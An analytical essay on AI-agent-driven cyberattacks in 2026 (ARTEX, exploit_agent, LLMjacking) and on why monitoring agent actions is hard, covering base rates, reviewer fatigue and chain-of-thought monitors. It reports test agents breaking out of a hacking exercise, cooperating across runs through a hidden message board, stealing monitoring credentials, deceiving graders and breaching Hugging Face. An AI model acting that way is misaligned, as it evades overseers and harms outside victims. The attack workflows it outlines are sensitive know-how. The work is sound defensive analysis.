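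ARTEX quickly spread beyond one group. On 13 November, the FBI warned that various attackers had used it since at least August, and that some had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* adds that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

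News reports can easily present attempted intrusions as successful ones, as happened after intruders compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that many IT providers use for their customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, describing the same alert, reports only attempted sign-ins to that many. According to iAfrica, the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, about 7% of 2,250.

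Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. Shivam reports that Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX dashboards, 1,608 of them still publicly accessible. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that these numbers are a poor guide to the number of attacks, because legitimate testers use such tools too. They also don't show how many jobs each dashboard ran or how many organisations suffered a loss, the article adds.

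### Attacks without an approver

Within a few months of 2026, Google's threat researchers went from doubting that attackers had automated their operations to concluding that they partly had. Their September report included the six-hour credential theft that a criminal ran from a victim's cloud account. The attacker had written instructions that let the agents manage the search for vulnerable systems, fix problems and change the internet addresses they attacked from without manual help. But the researchers wrote that they had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild", Help Net Security reports.

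A November report described attackers who had automated both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence was an exposed server running a group of agents called exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security, the agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it. Data on the victims suggested the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

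Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes exploit_agent as a system that "independently discovered" vulnerabilities, which is true only in a limited sense because the vendors had already found and fixed the flaws. A note in one settings file calls the system a "pilot". The server also held stolen data, but this may have come from ordinary password-guessing scripts on the same server rather than from the automatic exploits. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking with no human involvement. Rediff's description and Nambiar's statement can both be true if exploit_agent automated only part of an intrusion.

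Amazon recorded what it believes was an autonomous agent attacking one of its honeypots, a decoy that imitated an MCP server with tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. The attacker carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). It tested the fake credentials within ten seconds, set up lasting access and mapped the storage and user accounts. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). It reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error, while a fixed script could not have used tools it wasn't written for. The attacker also tried five ways of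 getting data out, and its longest pauses came when it changed strategy.

This is good evidence about who decided each step, but not about who picked the target or whether a person was watching and could have intervened.

In the clearest case of an agent choosing its own targets, the agent mistakenly exposed its session logs to the internet by starting a file server in its home directory. This let Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, read the logs. The agent ran on DeepSeek in a harness called Hermes Agent. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin's RSOC, reports that the operator sent one instruction over the messaging service Telegram. The agent then weighed how serious each flaw was against how widely people used the affected product, and chose a new target.

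### Captured plans

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Symantec captured attackers' full instructions for an agent with about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Its tasks included scanning for targets, stealing credentials and installing programs that mine cryptocurrency. Symantec used a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service, and the attackers sent it their instructions in the hope of using its model for free. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the honeypot didn't run the attackers' tools, so the 100,000 figure is the limit in the instructions rather than a count of observed actions. At 1,500 commands an hour, a rate that CrowdStrike has seen attackers exceed with ARTEX, the agent would need almost three days to reach that limit.

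The security company TrendAI found that in October, attackers using the open-source harness CyberStrikeAI had 44 agents check at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. According to NDTV, the reports on the organisations shared a format and each had its own log of evidence, which suggests an automated process. The agents had roles for every stage of an attack, including data theft, but a report on an organisation's weaknesses doesn't establish that anyone broke in. There is better evidence of harm from a separate, less autonomous operation that TrendAI studied, in which a human operator used a model to speed up planning and build tools, and stole commercial records, Windows credentials and email.

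| Case | Level | Evidence for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| TrendAI's case of a human operator with a model | Assisted | Investigation of an actual theft |
| GTG-1002 | Supervised | Anthropic's account of activity on its own service |
| Vapor Panda | Supervised | Transcripts with the operator's instructions |
| Kaspersky's case | By hand, then supervised or delegated | Commands from the attackers' server |
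| Other ARTEX attacks in the FBI's alert | Supervised or delegated | ARTEX allows both |
| TrendAI's CyberStrikeAI case | Supervised or delegated | Uniform reports on 19 organisations |
| Six-hour credential theft | Delegated | The attacker's instructions and the stolen credentials |
| exploit_agent | Delegated, for exploitation only | Contents of the attacker's server |
| Agent on Amazon's decoy | Delegated or self-directed | Timing and choice of commands |
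| Unit 42's case | Self-directed | The agent's session logs |
| Symantec's captured agent | Self-directed by design | Instructions only |

### What an attempt costs

A higher level of autonomy saves the operator's time, which limits how many organisations one person can attack. If an operator has *H* hours and each target takes *h* hours of attention, the number of targets is *N* = *H*/*h*. The expected profit is then

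*N* × (*pV* − *c*)

where *p* is the chance of success per target, *V* the value of a success and *c* the cost of an attempt.

An agent can be worth using even if it succeeds much less often than its operator, because she can attack many more targets in the same time. Suppose an operator has 100 hours. Working by hand, she spends ten hours on each target and succeeds against 30% of them, so she attacks ten organisations and breaks into three. With agents, she spends half an hour on each and can attack 200. Even if only 4.5% of those attacks succeed, the low estimate for Vapor Panda, she breaks into nine.

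The cost *c* depends on the model. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens. Criminals resell model access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security, so those tokens would cost between $140 and $35,000. If the stolen data is worth $10,000, as in the earlier example, the break-even chance of success is 1.4% at the lower price, and at the higher price even a successful attack would lose money. Vapor Panda may have paid less by running models on its own machines, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* suggests.

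Attackers choose models partly on price. The FBI found that attackers' copies of ARTEX mostly use DeepSeek's Flash models because they are capable and cheap and show no resistance when the operator calls the work penetration testing. In September, Google still named the cost of the best models and of computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers.

### Stolen model access

An attacker can avoid the cost by using someone else's account, a practice known as LLMjacking. In the worst cases that Google's incident responders handled in 2026, fraudulent charges reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. In another case, a group of hijacked machines made millions of requests with leaked credentials in about 24 hours. Stolen access also hides the attacker's identity and makes the developer's bans less effective, since the banned account belongs to the victim.

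Amazon found attackers using stolen API keys, which let software use an AI model at the owner's expense, to steal more keys. From 3 October to 5 November, ARTEX agents searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, took their keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool that paid for the agents' own model use. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon learned this from the agents' working notes, which the agents included in requests to Amazon's decoys. People told the agents which countries to search and in what order, while the agents found individual victims, so the campaign falls between delegated and self-directed. The notes listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily breached all of them.

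Whether a campaign that runs on stolen keys can sustain itself depends on how long the keys last before their owners cancel them. For example, if $100 worth of model use finds keys that are good for another $150, the campaign grows without any money from the attackers. If spending limits and faster cancellation reduce the yield to $50, it shrinks with each round and soon needs outside money.

Attackers are looking for such systems. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in popular AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. These are counts of attempts, and one automated attacker can make millions. Some hijacked systems may never be used in an attack. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes an intruder who loaded hacking tools onto someone else's model server but gave the model no target.

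### From patch to exploit

A patch reveals information about the flaw it repairs. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update, find the changed lines, work out what input the old version mishandled and write an exploit for machines that haven't been updated. Skilled people have long done this by hand for flaws that looked valuable. A system like exploit_agent can attempt this on every update to a popular application.

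Google's vulnerability counts for 2026 are consistent with faster work of this kind. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The last row of the table is a subtraction that assumes both of Google's averages cover the same vulnerabilities.

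| Exploited vulnerabilities, monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Remainder (n-days) | 2.5 | 7 |

The n-days account for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional exploited vulnerabilities a month. Much of the rise in zero-days comes from August, when there were 22. Zero-days averaged 11 a month from January to August, or roughly 9.4 if August is excluded.

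None of these counts measures how much of the growth is due to AI. Investigators usually can't tell from an exploit who or what wrote it. Google suggests only that AI tools may be making n-days easier to exploit. Its researchers also warn that the monthly numbers are so small that a single campaign or a vendor's release schedule can shift them, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Human experts already produced many zero-days. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports that Google traced the first use of 15 of 42 zero-days from 2025 to companies that sell spyware.

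The public catalogue of vulnerabilities understates AI's part in discovering them, because it has no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without listing them. But automatic listing can inflate the total number of entries. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* cites about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and Google saw no exploited zero-days among them.

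Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the small rise in zero-days. AI may not yet be good enough to find important new flaws in widely used software, or attackers may be finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks secrecy is less likely because so many defenders are also searching with AI. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra exploited several zero-days in widely used software, which casts doubt on the first explanation for the newest closed models, but most attackers seem to be using cheaper models.

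### The sceptical case

Sceptics can find support in nearly all of these investigations, since the techniques are old. Symantec found nothing novel in the agent it captured, and the keys that opened the Greek mail server had been in a file for years. Nicholas Butts of Microsoft told NDTV that even state hackers' experiments with AI "are still far away from the best humans".

The attackers' agents are also careless. Google's researchers say that current harnesses "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. ARTEX leaves its own name in commands and account roles, and National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* passes on CrowdStrike's advice to search them for "artx" and "artex". The agent Unit 42 described published its own files, and the key thieves' agents exposed their notes to Amazon.

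Agents make things up, too. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intruder, studied by the security company Sysdig, who used a model to gain administrator access to a cloud account in under ten minutes. The intruder also tried to enter accounts that didn't exist, some with numbers made of ascending or descending digits. After patches for two flaws in PHP, a language for building websites, came out in October, hundreds of nonworking exploits appeared online.

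People directed most of the operations with confirmed victims, and their skill may have mattered more than the agents' abilities. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* finds that an attacker's skill largely determines how much AI helps. Skilled attackers have built highly effective systems, while unskilled ones get tools that technically work but that they can't improve. On this view, security vendors have given a new name to ordinary hacking with better tools.

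Most of the sceptic's argument is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the sceptic wants. The evidence comes disproportionately from attackers who left servers open or attacked decoys, so it probably makes attackers look clumsier than they are on average. Setting off alarms also matters less if the intruder is fast. The FBI warns that ARTEX's traffic may set off alarms but that its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. Microsoft has reported an agent that went from searching for credentials to extracting cloud secrets in five minutes.

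Mistakes waste less of the attackers' time than the defenders'. An attacker loses a fraction of a second to an invented account number, while the security community had to check each of the fake PHP exploits. Defenders can also take only limited comfort when attacks rely on old weaknesses. On 24 November, the UK's NCSC reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Eurasia Review's account, many of the weaknesses were familiar, but attackers could now exploit them faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

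The sceptic has a stronger case about who benefits, because so far there is better evidence that agents help existing groups do more than that they turn novices into capable intruders. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks, but that fits Talos's findings less well. CrowdStrike regards Vapor Panda as a sophisticated group that became able to attack hundreds of organisations at once, whereas Nambiar dismissed the campaign as the work of unskilled hackers.

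Automated attacks don't always succeed. Amazon reported that some long attempts failed in a campaign against universities in East Asia, but that in one case the attackers found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Korea JoongAng Daily that organisations can still detect such attacks if they can see activity on their systems and monitor it around the clock. Unlike large companies, many of the schools and small suppliers that cheap attacks now reach can't afford that level of monitoring.

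### Finding flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected defenders access to models with strong cyber capabilities for this purpose. Google uses one agent, Big Sleep, to find vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, to fix them.

The AI-developed zero-day exploit that Google announced in May was a script for bypassing two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found the flaw first and worked with the vendor on a patch. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says this stopped the attack before it started, while Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

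Finding a flaw can also help attackers, because they can use the patch and the announcement to locate it. An AI research agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which companies use to manage other machines. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) notes that Google considers such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend. Half of the flaws that Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others, though this may largely reflect where researchers point their agents.

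The balance depends on how quickly organisations install patches. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the patch every *h* days, and an exploit appears on day *E*. The share of machines still open on that day is 2^(−*E*/*h*), and the average time for which a machine is open to the exploit is

(*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*E*/*h*)

If *h* is 30 days and an exploit takes 30 days to appear, half the machines are still unpatched when it does, and the average exposure is about 22 days. If agents cut the delay to four days, 91% are unpatched and the average rises to 39 days. Cutting the delay to one day adds only about three days of exposure. But if organisations patch ten times as fast, so that *h* is three days, 40% of machines are unpatched when an exploit appears on day four, and the average exposure falls below two days. These patching rates are invented, and real organisations have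 some machines that they never patch. Even so, once exploits arrive within days, faster patching reduces exposure far more than even faster exploits increase it.

AI-assisted discovery therefore helps most where the company that finds the flaw also runs the software. A cloud provider can fix its own service before anyone outside knows about the flaw. BeyondTrust customers who run their own installations have to install the update themselves, and some may hear of it after attackers do.

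Organisations cannot install every patch at once. Almost 350 vulnerabilities a day were disclosed in August, and Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026. Google recommends combining automatic patching with information about which vulnerabilities attackers are exploiting, so that staff can deal with exposed and valuable systems first.

Patching also doesn't protect against stolen credentials. Even a fully updated mail server would have accepted the Greek organisation's old keys, which the organisation could have replaced without AI.

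## Why the volume of logged actions strains monitoring

A company that can't keep out every intruder, or keep every agent within its authorised scope, has to notice harmful actions and stop them in time. Logging all of those actions may not help, because recording is only the first of four tasks called monitoring.

Logging records events. Detection picks out the events that look harmful and raises alerts. Review, usually done by a person, determines what an alert means. Intervention stops the run, revokes the credential or cuts the connection.

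Each job can fail while the other three work. Even an excellent detector can't flag an action that wasn't logged. If the logs are complete, the detector may still have no rule that fits the behaviour. A tired analyst may close an alert after ten seconds, and an analyst who understands it may have no authority to stop another team's experiment.

If stopping a harmful action takes four steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time when the previous one has succeeded, the company stops a harmful action 0.95^4, or about 81%, of the time. Perfect detection would raise this only to about 86%, because the other three steps could still fail. Detection and review are much harder than these percentages suggest when there are many actions to check, because nearly all of them are harmless.

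### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and mistakenly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it would correctly flag about 10 actions and mistakenly flag about 1,000, so only about 1% of its alerts would be correct.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines the false positive rate as the probability of an alert given that there is no intrusion. An analyst with an alert on the screen needs the reverse, the probability of harm given that there is an alert. This is the monitor's precision. If *b* is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), *D* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

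Precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The monitor flags 9.9 of the 10 harmful actions on average. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. The analysts receive about 1,010 alerts a day, and about 1% of them are for harmful actions. At five minutes each, the alerts take 84 hours to review, which is a full day's work for more than ten people.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recounts Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that a useful intrusion detector needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Data mining, the popular method at the time, failed because its false alarm rate stayed too high. Erbacher thinks people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low the rate has to be. The argument applies mainly to detectors that look for unusual behaviour rather than those that match known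 attack signatures.

For half the alerts to be real, the false alerts must equal the true ones:

*f* = *bD* / (1 − *b*) ≈ 0.0000099

The false positive rate would have to fall from about one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. Improving detection would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would add only one true alert every ten days on average and would still raise the thousand false ones.

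An alert with 1% precision is still informative, since it raises the probability that an action is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. The survey describes a measure that takes the base rate into account, the fraction by which the detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether an event is an intrusion. (This is the mutual information between the output and the event's true status, divided by the entropy of the true status.) It is about 0.54 for this monitor and 0.88 for one with the lower false positive rate. The problem with the first monitor is the work needed to find the ten real alerts among the false ones.

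The base rate is also a guess, because a company can count only the harmful actions it has found, and it can change abruptly. On a day with 1,000 harmful actions instead of 10, the same monitor would have a precision of about 50%. A large, noisy attack is therefore much easier to recognise than a single theft, unless months of false alarms have led analysts to assume that new alerts are false too.

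### Counting runs instead of actions

One remedy is to review whole runs. Suppose the million actions come from 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, and the ten harmful actions are split evenly between two runs. The result depends on how the monitor uses flagged actions to decide which runs to flag.

| Rule | Alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Report every flagged action | 1,010 actions | 1% |
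| Report every run with at least one flagged action | 633 runs | 0.3% |
| Report every run with at least five flagged actions | 6 runs | About 35% |
| Judge each run as a whole, with 99% detection and 0.1% false positives | 3 runs | 66% |

The second rule makes precision worse because a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring five flags works much better if false flags are independent, but it would catch a run with a single harmful action only about 2% of the time. The last rule has the best figures because it makes the strongest assumption, which is that a monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate on single commands will have the same rate on transcripts a thousand actions long. That assumption may not hold.

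Reviewing a whole run also takes longer than reviewing a single action, and a monitor that waits for the run to end may detect harm only after it has happened. Harm can also span several runs. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents found credentials in one run and posted them for agents in other runs to use, so a reviewer who read each transcript separately would have missed much of the cooperation.

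### Harmless steps, harmful sequences

Some harm can only be detected by looking at several actions together. An agent may open a customer list, convert it to a spreadsheet and send a spreadsheet to a supplier. Each step is routine, but if the spreadsheet sent is the customer list, the company has leaked its customers' data. To detect the leak, a monitor has to trace the file sent in the third step back to the list opened in the first.

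Checking combinations of actions produces even more false alerts than checking single actions. A run of 1,000 actions contains 499,500 pairs, so a detector that tested every pair with a 0.1% false positive rate would raise about 500 false alerts in that run. Practical monitors must therefore track something specific, such as a file or a credential, from one action to the next. This requires detailed logs and the examination of longer sequences than most rules cover.

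Defenders can't rely on the order of the steps either. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* reports that, after studying an attack on an internet provider, Microsoft advised defenders to assume, until the records show otherwise, that stages such as searching a network, stealing credentials and collecting data may overlap. A rule that waits for one stage to finish before looking for the next could miss an attack that runs several at once.

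### What happens to the reviewer

The example's 84 hours assume that every alert gets five minutes of careful review, even at the end of the day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people can work like this. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. Agents also produce plans, reasoning text and tool results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Reid and colleagues list this saturation of human oversight among the failures of multi-agent systems.

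Practice may not make people better at monitoring agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to take over when it fails. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their position paper relies heavily on studies of other kinds of automation, and they describe the evidence on coding agents as early.

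Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to quantify the problem. He studied a guard, software that either allows an agent's proposed action or escalates it to a person. He chose 125 actions by coding agents, mostly difficult ones, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model gave the others a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard escalated every action that scored above a chosen threshold.

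Turan assigned a penalty of 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the guard should have blocked. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. To avoid missing any dangerous action, the guard had to escalate practically all the safe ones too. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio partly produces this result, and the choice of hard cases also contributes.

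The reviewers didn't agree on which actions were dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. He measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The three reviewers, all characters played by a model, had a kappa of 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The majority's label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. Real people might agree more or less than this, but if competent reviewers do disagree this much, a claim of "99% detection" depends heavily on whose labels the tester used.

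The last part of the study simulated fatigue. Turan assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. After ℓ reviews, the chance of a correct decision is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is right every time up to the 25th review, half the time by the 50th, and 20% of the time from the 65th on. Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard escalated.

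| Reviewer's capacity *C* | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending the reviewer fewer actions prevented more harm. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers, not as a finding about them. The case for reducing escalations is also less clear than the table suggests, because even the best setting missed at least 22% of the dangerous actions, and a company could add reviewers instead. In Turan's model, five fresh reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could check all 125 actions without error. The 1,010 daily alerts in the earlier example would require 41 such reviewers.

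### Five minutes

Adding reviewers lets a team handle more alerts, but it doesn't slow attacks down. According to Microsoft's annual defence report of October 2026, as covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*, AI has cut the time attackers need for parts of an intrusion from days to minutes.

Microsoft published its best-known example on 5 November. An agent searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found a secret that an application used to prove its identity. The agent signed in as that application and began extracting data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud service that stores passwords and keys. The whole sequence took five minutes. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, and it succeeded with the correct version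 about 28 seconds later.

The sources differ on which software carried out the five-minute intrusion. Help Net Security attributes it to ARTEX, the penetration-testing tool that Vapor Panda used. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The summary of Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) says that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for exposed secrets and that agents then used the compromised applications. This makes it likely that ARTEX was responsible, but doesn't confirm it. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average.

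The attack on the internet provider was also fast. The intruders queried subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected. Within 13 minutes they had placed their own programs on three more servers. Microsoft believes an AI tool assisted parts of the operation but doesn't claim it was fully autonomous.

It is hard for people to respond at this speed. The company in the earlier example receives about 42 alerts an hour, and one analyst can handle 12. Four analysts on duty day and night, which takes about 17 full-time employees, can just keep up. But alerts arrive unevenly, and in a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, an alert would wait an average of about seven and a half minutes before anyone opened it. A fifth analyst on each shift would cut that wait to a little over a minute, but the review would still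 take an average of five minutes, as long as the whole theft took in Microsoft's case.

Speed can also make an attack easier to notice. Microsoft found that the attack on the internet provider left many traces because the intruders adapted quickly and repeated work. It advises defenders to look for series of failed attempts quickly followed by a different method. Cybersecurity360 reports similar advice about ARTEX, whose clearest sign is a burst of varied, unusual requests from one source. These signs help defenders detect an attack, but a person who then spends an hour reviewing it will still be too late.

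### OpenAI's three alerts

The record of OpenAI's alerts in the summer of 2026 can be used to check whether volume was the problem in practice. Three times before the company understood what its agents had done, a monitoring system raised an alert and people investigated.

| Alert | What the responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were using the Artifactory package repository as a message board and as a route through the network | Let the test continue |
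| 5 July | Someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory and installed programs in it | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Agents had broken into OpenAI's own research systems | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert |

A port sweep, a systematic check of which network services respond, triggered the first alert. According to OpenAI, the responders traced it to the test that caused it and found the message board and the agents' use of Artifactory to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Logging, detection and most of the review had worked two weeks before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. The agents kept their administrator access for another week and began running their own programs in Artifactory on 29 June.

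The decision is easier to understand because these agents had been told to hack something. A port sweep would be alarming in an accounts department, but most of the suspicious activity around these agents was legitimate. This is the same base-rate problem, applied to a person's judgement instead of a detector's threshold. It doesn't fully excuse the decision, because the responders had found a message board and a route through the network, and the test didn't call for either.

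On 5 July, the responders dealt quickly with the break-in but not with the cooperation among the agents, which their leaders did not yet see as significant. Yet on-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier, and another internal team had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a company that missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Nobody at OpenAI both had all the information and was responsible for acting on it.

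The 19 July alert about unusual use of Artifactory's identities arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine that hosted Artifactory. At 16:48, one agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. OpenAI reported that all runs of the model family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version still running on 29 July.

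### Volume, judgement and authority

People opened all three alerts, so none was lost in a queue, and on 27 June and 5 July they established much of what had happened. The immediate failures were poor judgement on 27 June, a lack of shared knowledge and ownership on 5 July, and slow intervention on 19 July.

OpenAI's later changes support the view that too many alerts was not the main problem. The company is writing down which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part and who may decide to pause or terminate an activity. It is also building tools that can find and halt every run of a given kind.

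But volume may still have mattered in ways the alerts don't show. OpenAI's account mentions no alert between 5 July and 19 July, when agents reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and copied its code. The agents' reasoning text described much of this openly, but nobody was reading it. OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning text had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs. We don't know whether the cost of covering so many runs influenced that choice, or how many other alerts the responders had to handle in those weeks.

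So a bigger team of analysts probably would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI needed someone with the authority to stop the test in June, and a monitor on the agents' transcripts in July.

### Letting a model sort the alerts

A company can have a second model read the alerts first and pass only the serious ones to people. If this model passes on 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, the 1,010 alerts a day fall to about 59, of which 16% are real, and the review time falls from 84 hours to five. But the second model would miss about one harmful action every two days, in addition to the one every ten days that the first monitor misses.

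These percentages are probably optimistic, because the second model reviews only actions that the first has already flagged. If both models flag the same harmless actions, the second will remove few of the false alerts. OpenAI found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July transcripts, but this doesn't show how many false alerts a second model would remove, since a model that flags dangerous actions may also flag many harmless ones.

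In Turan's tests on difficult cases, a larger model improved the guard only slightly. When he replaced Claude Haiku with Claude Sonnet, the error rate among actions the guard allowed without review, averaged over all thresholds, fell from 0.374 to 0.351. Sonnet could safely clear a small fraction of the actions by itself, whereas Haiku could clear none. Newer models may do much better, but they will still need a standard for what counts as dangerous, and the reviewers in the study disagreed about that.

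A sorting model also relies on its inputs, which include text written by attackers or misbehaving agents. Eurasia Review reports that Britain's 2026 cyber defence review supports using AI to handle large volumes of alerts and connect evidence, while emphasising trustworthy records and clear authority. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so a company can't assume its records are trustworthy.

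### Reading the chain of thought

A model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, can include a stated purpose, which ordinary logs lack. A log shows that an agent requested a file from Hugging Face, while the agent's reasoning text may include a plan to deceive the scorer. A monitor can use this text to distinguish between actions that look identical in the logs, which is the most direct way to reduce false positives without missing more harm.

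OpenAI has since extended this kind of monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every use of a model with tools. Monitors check the model's actions and available reasoning text for signs such as deception, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those paged can end the experiment. The company expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody responds.

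OpenAI claims that this system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because, according to OpenAI, the agents' reasoning was highly explicit, even about attempts to deceive the automated graders. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches of old transcripts. It also hasn't published a false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many other alerts the team would have received that week.

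Paging staff earlier wouldn't have been enough, since OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule is the more important change because responders now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it.

This default can make sense even when most alerts are false. If an alert has a 1% chance of being real and a pause would prevent a $1 million loss, the pause is worth up to $10,000. Pausing a research run until the next morning may cost less than that. But a thousand such pauses a day would stop research, so the rule still depends on a low false positive rate. If pages become frequent, staff will also be under pressure to declare them false within the half hour, and Mitchell and colleagues' concerns about fatigue would apply to them too.

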